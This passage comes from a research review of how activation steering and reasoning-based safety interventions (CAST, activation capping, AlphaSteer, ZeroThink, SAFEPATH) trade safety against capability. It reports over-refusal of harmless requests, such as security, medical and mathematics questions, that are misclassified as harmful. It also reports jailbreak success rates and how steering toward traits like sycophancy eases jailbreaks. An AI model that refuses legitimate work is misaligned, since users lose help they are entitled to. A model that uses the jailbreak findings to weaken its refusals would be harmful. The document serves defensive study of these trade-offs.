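The GSM8K loss mentioned earlier, which the budget did not cover, is more serious. It averaged 10.24 points at the 3-point settings. This average is informative, but the individual results are imprecise because Raj used only 64 GSM8K questions. For example, if steering made 10 right answers wrong and 3 wrong answers right, the loss would be 11 points, with a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to about 22. This imprecision helps explain why only 14 of the 56 combinations had a statistically supported loss. The other 42 could have had no loss or a large one.

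Averaging over 56 combinations reduces the noise, but less than it would if the tests were independent. All 56 used the same 64 questions, and the 14 combinations for each model shared one unsteered score. If a model did unusually well by chance without steering, all 14 of its losses would look too large. The average also hides a wide range of losses, which tended to be larger with stronger steering.

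The multiple-choice tests probably missed the damage because, as Bhandari and Wade found, a one-letter answer gives the vector few chances to act. HellaSwag may be a partial exception because it compares the probabilities of whole passages, so the vector can affect many tokens. In three of the four models, it was often the benchmark that limited the steering strength.

Even when a setting stayed within its budget, the safety benefit did not always carry over to ordinary conversation. Raj had a language model grade free-form answers for refusal on a scale from 0 to 4. Steering away from refusal lowered the score from 2.62 to 2.25, but steering towards refusal also lowered it slightly, to 2.51. A developer who relied on the multiple-choice results could have accepted a loss in mathematics for a safety gain that did not appear in free-form answers.

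### Steering compared with asking

The system prompt in the Phi-3 Mini experiment caused no measurable loss in mathematics performance, which raises the question of whether steering is worth its side effects. Yang and colleagues addressed this by applying a set of tests called SteerScope to 19 steering methods and four baselines on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. Two of the baselines used prompts, and the other two used further training.

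The task was to make a model bring a given concept into its answers. The 500 concepts were mostly topics, and few related to safety. A language model graded how clearly each answer expressed the concept, from 0 to 2. The researchers tracked side effects with eleven other measures, including fluency, relevance to the question, MMLU, easy problems from the MATH benchmark, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks. They expressed each loss as a share of the measure's full range and averaged the eleven.

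Prompting did better than steering because every steering method with a stronger effect also caused more side effects on average. A-PSR, which learns how strongly to steer at each token and acts on every layer, raised concept expression by 1.20 points in the smaller model and 1.30 in the larger. Its side effects averaged 11% and 12% of the range.

A separate comparison on 50 text topics in the smaller model shows what the choice looks like in practice:

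| Gemma 2 2B, English prompts (scales of 0 to 2) | Gain in concept expression | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for each concept | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Simple difference between averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

The simple difference, which is close to the kind of vector Raj used, had about a third of the prompt's effect and did more harm. A-PSR had a larger effect than the prompt could achieve, but its answers strayed much more from the question.

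The averages depend on how much each side effect counts, so the researchers tried a million random sets of weights. When they drew the weights evenly from all possible sets, prompting remained unbeaten on the two criteria together in more than 99.8% of draws. When they concentrated the weight on a few measures, the figure fell to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger. So a developer who cares about only one or two side effects might find a steering method that does better than a prompt.

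The comparison may differ for safety, because an attacker can write text to override a system prompt. In the experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, the prompt raised refusals of harmful requests to only 70%, compared with 91% for the milder clamp. But the prompt did better on average against attacks that build up to a harmful request over several turns. These attacks succeeded 56% of the time with no defence, 43% with the clamp at 10, 33% with the clamp at 12 and 29% with the system prompt. The prompt also made the model refuse more of the harmless questions in XSTest than either clamp did. The better approach depends on which attacks a developer expects and how much accuracy matters.

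A third approach in the same study combined the two, using the system prompt and forcing 64 of the model's attention heads (the parts that decide which earlier tokens to draw on) to give it more weight. Refusals of harmful prompts rose to 92%, while accuracy fell to 69.1% on GSM8K and 56.3% on MMLU. All three figures are about the same as with the clamp at 10. So losses of this size can occur without a sparse autoencoder, even when the steering only increases attention to an instruction that did not lower mathematics accuracy by itself.

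### A study that found little change

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, concluded by contrast that steering preserves general capabilities. They steered six models of 3 to 32 billion parameters with vectors built from contrasting pairs. For three of the steered behaviours, they measured accuracy on MMLU and on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, and reported that the largest change was typically below 5 points.

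Their detailed results are less reassuring. Across six models and two benchmarks, the largest change in accuracy was below 5 points for ten of the twelve model-benchmark pairs. The other two pairs were both on MMLU. Llama 2 7B fell from 59.6% to as low as 51.1%, and it lost accuracy in all six steered settings, by 6 points on average. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 46.1% to as high as 58.4%.

That rise is hard to trust. Without steering, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 20 points below the 3-billion-parameter one, which suggests a problem with the baseline. Perhaps the software could not read many of the model's answers until steering happened to change their format.

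Several of the small changes are also uninformative. Gemma 7B scored 22.0% on MMLU in every setting, which is below the 25% expected from guessing, so it had no real accuracy to lose. Each of the four Qwen models had the same TriviaQA score in every setting, to the first decimal place. Steering that reached the answers would almost certainly have changed at least a few of them, so the vector was probably not affecting the scored output in these tests. Excluding these five results leaves seven changes, two of which exceed 5 points.

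The description of the method also leaves unclear which tokens the vector is added to. In one passage, the software adds it to the tokens of the prompt, and in another, to the tokens after the prompt. If the second passage is right, the vector would have had little chance to affect a one-letter MMLU answer.

It is tempting to put the whole disagreement with the other studies down to the choice of benchmark, since Li and colleagues did not test mathematics. The results of the three studies suggest that this is only part of the explanation:

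| Study | How the researchers set the strength | Change on MMLU | Change on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, Phi-3 Mini, clamp at 10 | To balance refusals against losses | −10.2 points | −12.5 points |
| Raj, 3-point budget | To stay within 3 points on three benchmarks | Small by design | −10.2 points on average |
| Li and colleagues, six models | Same range of multipliers for all | From −8.5 to +12.3 points | Not tested |

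Raj's results support the idea that the benchmark matters, because the same settings passed on multiple-choice questions but did worse on mathematics. But Phi-3 Mini lost 10 points on MMLU itself, so the test can detect damage when steering is strong enough and acts on enough of the text. The studies differ in steering strength, tokens steered and benchmarks, and no experiment has varied these one at a time across all three set-ups. Until one does, the 5-point figure is weak evidence of how much steering harms multi-step reasoning.

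### Side effects on other behaviour

Capability benchmarks also leave out changes in a model's behaviour, some of which directly affect safety. Li and colleagues mainly studied whether steering towards traits with no obvious link to refusal makes jailbreaks easier. It often did. Depending on the trait and model, steering raised the success rate of simple jailbreaks by up to 57 points or lowered it by up to 50. Steering towards sycophancy, for example, generally made models easier to jailbreak.

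*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* gives a much broader picture, covering 67 behaviours such as thoroughness, taking the initiative and detecting harmful intent. In three models of 4 to 12 billion parameters, the researchers steered each behaviour that could be steered reliably and had a language model score the answers for all 67. Steering one behaviour changed, on average, between a third and a half of the others, or roughly 22 to 33. The typical side effect moved the score by 0.20 to 0.25 on a four-point scale. The number of side effects varied widely between steered behaviours. In the smallest model, steering towards initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering towards detecting harmful intent changed only 9.

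Most of the variation was in how elaborate or terse steering made the answers. This could affect reasoning, since a model that writes less has less room to work out an answer, but the study measured judged behaviour, not accuracy.

The side effects also depended on which trait was steered. In the smallest model, steering towards thoroughness made answers more open about uncertainty, but steering towards openness about uncertainty made them less thorough. How closely two steering vectors point in the same direction is the same whichever comes first, so it is hard to predict side effects from that similarity. In these tests, it explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. A model of how a change travels through the later layers did better. In 68% to 78% of cases, it correctly predicted whether a major side effect would be an increase or a decrease.

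The two studies seem to disagree about refusal, but they measured different things. Li and colleagues found that vectors pointing away from a model's refusal direction made jailbreaks easier. For one type of attack, the correlation was stronger than 0.9 in five of their six models. *Forecasting Side Effects* found that similarity to the refusal direction did not predict the effect on refusal. Li and colleagues counted successful jailbreaks and used only nine vectors per model, chosen from well-known alignment traits. *Forecasting Side Effects* used about 50 vectors per model and scored refusal on prompts that were mostly ordinary requests. Similarity to the refusal direction may therefore be a useful warning sign for jailbreaks but not a general test of whether a vector is safe.

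### Why does accuracy fall?

O'Brien and colleagues say the losses in their study surprised them, and they offer no explanation. Two explanations common in the field each have some support, but most of the evidence concerns behaviour rather than reasoning.

One is that the directions are entangled, meaning that a vector for one behaviour also contains part of something else the model uses. The best causal evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who removed the part of each steering vector that lay along the refusal direction *r*, a vector of length 1:

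*v*ₙₑᵥ = *v* − (*v* · *r*) × *r*

If *v* is (3, 4) and *r* is (1, 0), the dot product *v* · *r* is 3, and the new vector is (0, 4). The new vector can no longer push the model directly towards or away from refusal at that layer. In the five larger models, removing the overlap with refusal reduced the average effect of steering on jailbreak success by about 15% to 25%. So the overlap caused some of the side effects, but most of them remained. The researchers suggest that refusal may involve more than one direction, or that later layers may recreate the removed part.

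That experiment explains changes in safety but not mistakes in arithmetic. Yang and colleagues ran the nearest equivalent test for capability on the smaller Gemma model. Some steering methods slightly improved MMLU accuracy at low strength, and reversing the vector removed the gain or turned it into a loss. If only the strength of the steering mattered, both directions should have had the same effect.

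The other explanation is that steering pushes activations outside their normal range. The later layers learned to process residual streams of the kind that occur in training, and a large enough addition gives them something they have never had to handle. (Activation capping, which limits activations only when they pass a set boundary, is one response to this concern.)

Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide indirect support in *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*. They compared four ways of building steering vectors in Gemma 2 2B and scaled all the vectors to the same length. With each method, MMLU and MMLU-Pro accuracy stayed close to normal below a strength of about 50, fell sharply between 50 and 150, and then approached zero. Since accuracy fell over the same range for all four kinds of vector, a vector's size seems to affect accuracy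 whatever its direction. A score near zero is well below what guessing would produce, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers. The evidence is limited because the tests used only five questions from each MMLU subject and vectors for three targets (anger, Christian evangelism and conspiracy theories), and Soo and colleagues did not measure how far the activations had moved from their usual range.

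The sudden collapse of Llama's GSM8K score fits this explanation, as does Raj's finding that stronger steering tended to cause larger losses. But entanglement could produce the same pattern, because stronger steering along an entangled direction should also do more damage.

Random vectors could help separate the effect of a steering vector's length from the effect of its direction. Raj and *Forecasting Side Effects* both tested random vectors and found that they hardly changed behaviour, which shows that the intended effects depend on direction. Neither reported GSM8K accuracy with random vectors. If random vectors of the same length lowered accuracy as much as a refusal vector does, length would be the main problem, and developers would need weaker or less frequent steering. If they barely lowered accuracy, the refusal vector's direction would be the problem, and developers could look for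 another direction that produces refusals without the same loss, as one of Llama's two refusal features appeared to do.

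## Does intervening only when needed remove the cost?

Steering only when needed can bring the average loss of accuracy close to zero if ordinary requests rarely trigger it. In some tests they triggered it constantly. One conditional method left three models unable to solve any of the problems on a mathematics test, and one threshold for honesty lowered a 70-billion-parameter model's MMLU score by 16 points. Even a method with a small average loss can badly affect the few harmless requests it misclassifies as harmful.

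Developers can limit steering by turning it on only when a test triggers it, changing an activation only when it leaves its normal range, or choosing a direction that has little effect on harmless inputs.

### Switching steering on with a test

The test can be a separate classifier, like the guard model in CARE. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, use the model's own activations instead. (This is a different group from the one behind *The Format Tax*.) Their method, known as CAST, needs two vectors. A behaviour vector *v* pushes the model towards refusing, and a condition vector *c* points in a direction typical of harmful requests:

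new activations = *h* + *f* × *α* × *v*

Here *h* is the residual stream and *f* is a switch. The software compares *h* with its projection onto *c*, the part of *h* that lies along *c*. If their cosine similarity exceeds a threshold, *f* is 1 and steering begins; otherwise *f* is 0. Suppose *c* is (1, 0) and the threshold is 0.5. If *h* is (3, 4), its projection is (3, 0) and the similarity is 0.6, so *f* is 1. If *h* is (1, 4), the similarity is 0.24, so *f* is 0.

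To build the condition vector for harm, Lee and colleagues generated 4,050 harmful requests in 45 categories and paired each with a random everyday instruction. They took the main direction of variation between the two sets, then searched for the layer and threshold that separated them best. Once the condition is met, the software adds the behaviour vector at every later step, so a false alarm means the rest of the answer is steered at full strength.

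Later tests of CAST on one model, Llama 3.1 8B, produced very different results. Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, found almost no change on MMLU. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, and Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, found large losses on GSM8K:

| Study | Behaviour steered | Test | No steering | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
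| Canesse and colleagues | Refusal | MMLU | 68.3% | 68.2% |
| Luo and colleagues | Truthfulness, accepting correction, seeking power or wealth | GSM8K | 75.2% | 41.8% |
| Sheng and colleagues | Refusal | GSM8K | 81% | 0% |

Sheng and colleagues also measured 0% on a harder mathematics test, and 0% on both tests for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B. They conclude that CAST misclassified the problems as malicious requests and made the models refuse. CAST was only a baseline for the researchers' own method, and a developer who checked mathematics before release would surely have moved the threshold, so the result shows how badly a trigger can fail rather than how CAST usually performs. But a standard over-refusal test would not have revealed the failure, because the same Llama model answered 90.0% of the harmless but alarming questions in XSTest with CAST, compared with 92.4% without it.

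Making the trigger stricter reduces false alarms but weakens the protection. In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025), a strict trigger made it hard to reduce toxic output, however strong the steering was, because the steering seldom switched on. CAST lowered MMLU scores in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model but not in the 7-billion-parameter version.

A selective trigger doesn't help if the intervention fails. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that CAST left over-refusal at 12%, the same as with no defence, but when harmful requests triggered it, the model produced repetitive text instead of a refusal. A harmless request that triggered it would probably get the same useless output.

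### Acting only outside the normal range

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, propose a gentler rule called activation capping. They recorded the activations of several models acting as ordinary assistants and while playing up to 275 characters, such as a ghost or a bard. The difference between the average activations in the two cases gives a direction, the Assistant Axis. Steering towards the assistant end of this axis weakens jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character who would help with a harmful request.

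Capping sets a minimum position along the axis:

*h* ← *h* − *v* × min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0)

Here *v* is the axis, scaled to length 1, and ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the dot product, which gives the position of the activations along it. The minimum position is *τ*. Suppose *v* is (1, 0) and *τ* is 4:

- **Above the minimum:** if *h* is (6, 7), its position is 6. Subtracting 4 gives 2, and the smaller of 2 and 0 is 0, so *h* stays at (6, 7).
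- **Below the minimum:** if *h* is (1, 7), its position is 1. Subtracting 4 gives −3, which is smaller than 0. The formula therefore adds 3 × *v*, and *h* becomes (4, 7).

The size of the push depends on how far the activations have fallen below the minimum. At a position of 3.9, the push would be only 0.1, so a mistake near the boundary does little damage. CAST, by contrast, applies its full vector as soon as the similarity crosses the threshold.

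Capping reduced harmful responses to these persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% in Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Neither model lost performance overall on IFEval, MMLU-Pro, GSM8K and EQ-Bench, a test of emotional intelligence. Without capping, the jailbreaks worked 65% to 89% of the time in the three models the researchers studied, so a relative reduction of 60% would still leave about a quarter to a third of all attempts successful.

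Lu and colleagues chose the setting using the same tests on which they reported its success. They tried different groups of layers and four values of *τ*, added up the changes on the four benchmarks, and picked the setting that best balanced the total change against the reduction in harm. They then checked it on a few long conversations. The capped models gave safer replies, but this check did not measure accuracy.

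Choosing the best of many results makes a method look better than it is. Suppose a developer tests 20 settings that each lower accuracy by 1 point, and chance shifts each measurement by about 1 point in either direction. If the errors are independent, the best setting will on average appear to raise accuracy by nearly 1 point. The bias in this study may be smaller because every setting was tested on the same questions, so their errors were partly correlated. It could hide a loss of a point or two but is unlikely to hide a 10-point loss.

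A more serious possibility is that capping may hurt performance on kinds of tasks the study didn't test. Raj's settings, for example, passed three benchmarks but failed on GSM8K. The capping study included GSM8K but no coding test, and the researchers turned off Qwen's thinking mode.

Capping may also intervene more often than its name suggests. The chosen minimum, *τ*, was close to the average position of an ordinary assistant response. If responses are spread fairly evenly around that average, about half of them fall below the minimum and receive at least a small push. The performance loss may therefore be small more because capping changes ordinary answers only slightly than because it leaves them alone.

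### Ordinary text on the wrong side of a threshold

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* shows what can happen when the push is not gentle. Its honesty steering, which caused the 16-point MMLU loss mentioned earlier, also acts only on tokens below a boundary. The study compares two rules for moving them:

- The target rule moves every token below the boundary to the same position, well inside the honest range.
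- The mirror rule moves each token by 2*α* times its distance from the boundary.

For Llama 3.3 70B, the chosen target was 36 standard deviations above the average honest response, and the chosen *α* was 4. Suppose the boundary is at 0, the target is at 10, and a token is just on the wrong side of the boundary, at −0.1. The target rule moves it by 10.1 and the mirror rule by 0.8.

Without steering, the model scored 82.2% on MMLU. The target rule reduced this to 65.8% and the mirror rule to 78.9%. Adding a fixed honesty vector to every token lowered the score by about 13 points, so steering selectively with the target rule reduced accuracy more than steering every token.

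The boundary came from a classifier trained on 50 scenarios in which the model reported its own failures either honestly or dishonestly. Exam questions don't involve reporting failures, so the training didn't determine which side of the boundary they should fall on. In Llama, ordinary tokens fell below or close to the boundary, and the target rule pushed many of them as if they were dishonest. In Qwen3.6-27B, the same rule lowered performance by only about 0.6 points. A developer can check for this problem in advance by running ordinary text through the model and counting the tokens that fall below the boundary.

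On Llama, the mirror rule preserved more accuracy than the target rule but improved honesty less. With a system prompt instructing it to be dishonest, the model scored 24 out of 100 for honesty. The target rule raised that score to 77, and the mirror rule raised it to 62. Because the two rules were not compared at the same level of honesty, some of the mirror rule's accuracy advantage may reflect weaker steering.

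### Choosing a direction that spares harmless inputs

AlphaSteer, the method from Sheng and colleagues, has no switch or boundary. It calculates a different push for each input:

new activations = *h* + *λ* × Δ*h*

The strength is *λ*, and Δ is a matrix that turns one vector into another. Δ*h* is meant to be almost zero for harmless requests and close to the refusal vector *r* for harmful ones.

The first part relies on a null space, the set of directions in which harmless activations are zero. Suppose harmless requests produce activations such as (5, 0) and (3, 0), where the second number is always 0. A matrix that sets the first number to zero turns all of them into (0, 0), but it turns a harmful request's (5, 2) into (0, 2). The researchers then fit the rest of the matrix to map what remains of the harmful activations as close as possible to *r*.

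A new harmless request might produce (5, 0.4). It would then receive a fifth of the refusal vector, because 0.4 is a fifth of 2. The protection therefore depends on the quality of the harmless examples used to build the matrix. It is also approximate, because real activations vary at least slightly in most directions, and the method treats the directions with the least variation as unused.

In the researchers' own tests, AlphaSteer kept nearly all the mathematical ability that constant steering destroyed:

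| GSM8K accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 81% | 96% | 79% |
| Refusal vector, always on | 65% | 1% | 0% |
| AlphaSteer | 84% | 95% | 79% |

Scores on the harder mathematics test changed by only 1 or 2 points. The average share of jailbreak attempts that failed rose from 21–48% to 92–98%. Because AlphaSteer and the always-on version use the same refusal vector, the comparison is good evidence that the constraint prevented the damage. However, the mathematics scores are all whole percentages, which suggests that each test had only about 100 questions, so small differences mean little.

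Canesse and colleagues obtained less favourable results on MMLU, where AlphaSteer lowered scores by 2.5 to 10.3 points in four models. The two studies shared only one model, Llama 3.1 8B, and used different capability tests, so their results do not directly contradict each other. But they show that preserving mathematics scores in one set of models does not guarantee preserving general knowledge in another.

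Luo and colleagues trace some of the damage from steering to the model's attention heads. In each head, every token produces a query, which the model compares with a key from every earlier token. Tokens with higher match scores get more attention. Suppose the price in a word problem scores 3 and a filler word scores 1. The price then gets e², or about 7.4, times as much attention as the filler word. If steering adds 2 to both scores, the ratio stays the same. If it lowers the price's score by 1.5 and raises the filler word's by 1.5, the filler word gets about 2.7 times as much attention as the price.

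In one of their examples of this kind of mistake, a steered model's answer stated that the cost of a pizza was missing, although the problem gave it.

The researchers first tried a constraint like AlphaSteer's, which removed the parts of the steering vector that changed the match scores most. This protected accuracy but also removed most of the steering, because a vector added to the query can work only by changing relative scores. Their solution, key-orthogonal steering, identifies the few tokens that normally receive 80% of the attention and removes only the parts of the vector that would move attention from those tokens to the rest. It does this in the 20% of attention heads most at risk and leaves the vector unchanged in the others.

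On Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary query steering lowered GSM8K accuracy from 75.2% to 22.5%, while the key-orthogonal version lowered it to 66.6%. The key-orthogonal version kept more than 95% of the steering effect, so this compares the two at nearly equal effect. CAST had a weaker steering effect and left accuracy at 41.8%. The steered behaviours did not include refusal, so the result may not carry over to a defence against jailbreaks. Key-orthogonal steering is always on, so its remaining loss of almost 9 points can affect any request.

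### How an average can hide the loss

For a method that switches on and off, the average loss on harmless requests is:

average loss = share of harmless requests that trigger it × loss when triggered

Suppose 2% of harmless requests trigger an intervention that lowers accuracy on them by 47 points, the GSM8K loss that O'Brien and colleagues measured in Phi-3 Mini with their stronger clamp always on. The average loss is 0.02 × 47, or about 0.9 points. Overall accuracy would drop from 82.5% to about 81.6%, which many developers would accept. But the entire loss would fall on the flagged 2%, where accuracy would be only 35.6%. In a test of 200 questions, about four would trigger the intervention and only about two more answers would be wrong, which is easy to mistake for chance.

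False triggers are also unlikely to fall evenly across users. If security questions make up 4% of harmless requests and half of them trigger the intervention, they account for the entire 2% false-trigger rate. Performance then drops by an average of 23.5 points for people who ask those questions and stays the same for everyone else.

Most interventions may fall on harmless requests even when the trigger is fairly accurate. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and the trigger flags 95% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it will flag 95 harmful ones and 1,998 harmless ones, so about 95% of the interventions will affect harmless requests.

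Canesse and colleagues measured this uneven effect. For each of four models, they collected 50 harmful prompts that the model had answered. Another language model then wrote ten harmless "neighbours" of each prompt, five that kept its structure and five that reused its alarming words. For a prompt requesting five ways to silence a pistol with common tools, one neighbour might ask for five ways to silence a squeaky door, and another might ask which laws apply to silencers.

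The table gives the change in MMLU accuracy and in the share of harmless neighbours that the model answered, both in percentage points:

| Model | CAST: MMLU | CAST: neighbours answered | AlphaSteer: MMLU | AlphaSteer: neighbours answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | −3.4 | −16.2 | −4.9 | −4.4 |
| Mistral 7B | −1.2 | −7.8 | −10.3 | −3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.1 | −26.3 | −2.5 | −23.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.5 | −22.0 | −10.2 | −4.0 |

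With CAST, Llama's MMLU score barely changed, but the model refused more than a quarter of the harmless neighbours. With AlphaSteer, Llama lost less on MMLU than Gemma did but refused far more neighbours, so neither measure can replace the other. The classifier that counted refusals agreed with human judgements about 93% of the time, which is accurate enough for differences of this size. Always-on steering was much worse, reducing the share of neighbours answered by 32 to 70 points.

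### Which harmless work is most likely to set it off?

An intervention meant only for harmful prompts may also affect legitimate security work. A penetration tester, who breaks into systems with their owners' permission, asks many of the same questions as a criminal. In the tests by Canesse and colleagues, 58% of the harmful prompts for Llama concerned cyberattacks, and many of the closely related harmless prompts used the same terms. Across all the models in the benchmark, the other harmful prompts concerned weapons, or crime, fraud and abuse, so historians, fraud investigators and journalists may face similar problems.

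The evidence about medicine is more indirect because the benchmark has no medical category, but the way Lee and colleagues built CAST's condition vector for harm gives some reason for concern. They contrasted harmful requests with random everyday instructions, so the vector can reflect any difference between the two groups, including subject and vocabulary. A pharmacist's question about a lethal dose probably looks more like a poisoning request than an everyday instruction. Adding harmless professional questions to the everyday set should help, since the vector would then have to depend more on the user's intent.

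Prompts without alarming words can also trigger an intervention. In Llama, AlphaSteer refused few of the neighbouring prompts that reused harmful terms but many of those that kept the structure of a harmful prompt. CAST also did worse on the prompts that kept the structure in Llama, but in Gemma it did worse on those that reused the terms. The mathematics problems that triggered CAST, and the exam questions that fell on the wrong side of the honesty boundary, had neither an alarming subject nor a harmful purpose. Developers therefore can't rely on intuition to predict which users an intervention will affect, and need to measure how often each kind of work triggers it and how accurate the answers are when it does.

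Activation capping would probably affect some users more than others. Lu and colleagues simulated conversations on four subjects and found that models stayed close to the assistant range when helping with code or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Requests to write in a particular author's voice also caused drift. Capping may protect a user in distress, but it could also give a novelist less convincing dialogue for a villain. None of the four benchmarks measured creative writing.

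What counts as a false alarm also depends on where the model is used. Lee and colleagues note that discussing medical advice may be harmful in some settings and essential in a medical chatbot. CAST can use a separate condition vector and threshold for each category of harm, so a hospital could relax the rule for drugs and keep the one for weapons. Its staff would get fewer false alarms, but the model would also be less likely to refuse someone there who asked about drugs in order to hurt a patient.

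## What happens over a long chain of reasoning?

A long chain of reasoning gives an intervention more chances to cause a mistake, but it also gives the model more chances to correct one. In the available tests, performance fell most when the intervention removed the reasoning. On a competition mathematics test, one model solved 21 of 30 problems without an intervention, 4 when it was made to skip its reasoning, and 22 when a short safety cue was added at the start of its reasoning. There is very little evidence on long agent tasks.

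### How small errors add up

Suppose every step of a task has the same chance of success, whatever happened before, and a single mistake ruins the result. Under these assumptions, which Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use as a starting point:

chance of completing the task = *p*^*t*

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 50-step task about 61% of the time. If an intervention lowers its per-step accuracy to 97%, it completes the same task only about 22% of the time. The longest task it can complete half the time shrinks from about 69 steps to 23.

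Real models do not fit these assumptions exactly. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. All but the smallest models almost always got the first turn right. When answering without writing out its reasoning, even Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

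Accuracy on each turn also fell as the task went on, partly because of the models' own earlier mistakes. When the researchers planted more errors in earlier turns, the models made more errors later. Larger models had the same problem, but models trained to reason before answering did not. An intervention that causes a few early mistakes could therefore lead to more mistakes later in a model that answers without reasoning first.

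### Recovering from a disturbance

Reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer, can often repair the damage. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) took correct solutions from nine such models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, altered the reasoning at a chosen point, and had the same model continue from there eight times. The alterations included random characters, an unrelated Wikipedia passage, a wrong step and an invented mathematical fact.

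In most cases, the models still got the right answer in more than half of their attempts. Larger models recovered more reliably, and early disturbances did more damage than late ones. Recovering from noise and planted errors sometimes made the reasoning more than three times as long.

Expressions of doubt such as "wait" or "let me check" seem to help models recover from mistakes. In one study, a second model paraphrased a model's reasoning, keeping the content but removing much of the doubt. The reasoning then became shorter and accuracy fell. An intervention that makes a model sound more confident might do similar harm, although the study did not test one.

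These results are encouraging for methods that act briefly, such as SafeDecoding, which changes only the first two tokens. They are weaker evidence about a steering vector applied at every token, because the vector also affects the tokens in which the model would check its work. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that every model had solved without a disturbance, and models may recover less often on problems they find difficult. Some interventions prevent recovery altogether. For example, steering the length of the reasoning made models loop or stop immediately.

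### Removing, shortening or redirecting the reasoning

A reasoning model writes its chain of thought between two markers. Software can write the beginning of that text itself and let the model continue:

- **ZeroThink** opens the reasoning and closes it again at once, leaving it empty.
- **LessThink** inserts a sentence stating that the question needs little thought, then closes the reasoning.
- **Zero-shot SAFEPATH** opens the reasoning with "Let's think about safety first" and leaves the model to continue.

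In effect, all three are masks that allow only one possible token at each of the first few steps.

*SafeChain* (2025), which introduced ZeroThink and LessThink, tested them on smaller models trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. In its tests on 310 harmful requests, 36% of the 7-billion-parameter model's responses were safe without an intervention, 94% with LessThink and over 99% with ZeroThink. Without a chain of thought, the model has no reasoning that could lead it to a harmful answer. Making the model think for longer raised the safe share only to 42%.

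Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *SAFEPATH*, measured what these methods cost in mathematics. The table gives the number of problems solved on AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, followed by the score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mostly easier competition problems:

| R1-distilled model | No intervention | ZeroThink | LessThink | Zero-shot SAFEPATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 11 (85.2%) | 2 (72.0%) | 3 (66.6%) | 9 (80.6%) |
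| 7B | 14 (94.8%) | 7 (81.2%) | 3 (72.0%) | 15 (94.6%) |
| 8B | 16 (90.4%) | 12 (86.2%) | 3 (66.4%) | 16 (80.6%) |
| 14B | 21 (94.8%) | 4 (76.2%) | 6 (77.6%) | 22 (93.8%) |
| 32B | 19 (95.2%) | 9 (82.6%) | 6 (80.8%) | 18 (95.0%) |

The next table gives the average harmfulness score on two safety tests, where lower is safer:

| R1-distilled model | No intervention | ZeroThink | LessThink | Zero-shot SAFEPATH |
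|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 55.0 | 6.9 | 34.8 | 38.9 |
| 7B | 45.3 | 4.3 | 15.2 | 18.5 |
| 8B | 36.8 | 4.1 | 10.2 | 15.3 |
| 14B | 32.9 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 13.3 |
| 32B | 25.9 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 11.8 |

ZeroThink made every model much safer but much worse at mathematics. LessThink is hard to recommend, since it was less safe than ZeroThink in every model and usually no better at mathematics. The safety cue preserved far more mathematical ability than either, but allowed more harmful answers.

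Jeung and colleagues describe the zero-shot cue as preserving reasoning, and the average score over AIME, MATH-500 and the science test GPQA fell by less than 3 points in every model. In the 8-billion-parameter model, however, the MATH-500 score fell by almost 10 points, and an 8-point rise in the GPQA score offset most of that loss in the average.

In the trained version of SAFEPATH, developers fine-tune the model to write the cue itself when it receives a harmful request. This changes the weights, so it is not a decoding-time intervention. The 7-billion-parameter model's MATH-500 score barely changed, from 94.8% to 94.4%, and it still solved 14 AIME problems. The 8-billion-parameter model's MATH-500 score fell from 90.4% to 84.0%, and it solved 15 AIME problems instead of 16. The average harmfulness scores fell to about 12 for the smaller model and 4 for the larger one, lower than with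 the zero-shot cue.

The wording of the cue matters a lot. When the researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter model to write "I think it's a harmful request" instead, its MATH-500 score fell to 47.6%. The model sometimes wrote this sentence in response to an ordinary math problem and then stopped without trying to solve it.

Running times were available for two of the models. These are the average times in seconds for a full run of each of the three reasoning tests:

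| Model | No intervention | ZeroThink | LessThink | Zero-shot SAFEPATH | Trained SAFEPATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 1,529 | 464 | 469 | 1,414 | 1,343 |
| 8B | 3,087 | 3,023 | 968 | 2,619 | 3,284 |

ZeroThink cut the 7-billion-parameter model's running time by about 70% but saved almost no time in the 8-billion-parameter model, which also lost less accuracy. The larger model probably worked through the problems in its visible answer after the software had closed the reasoning section. If so, ZeroThink only moved the reasoning, and the model's small loss of accuracy is not evidence that it could do without reasoning.

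### Interrupting the reasoning only when needed

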